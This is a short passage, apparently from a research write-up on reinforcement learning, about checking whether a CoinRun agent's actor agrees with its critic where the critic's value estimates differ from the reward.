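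The most demanding test of a trained actor is whether it agrees with the critic where the critic's estimates differ from the reward. CoinRun's actor passed part of this test by ignoring the coin, as its critic did, but failed when it ran through the permeable wall. Even complete agreement would leave some doubt, because the actor and critic learn from the same episodes, often through shared features, and could come to rely on the same feature without either learning it from the other.
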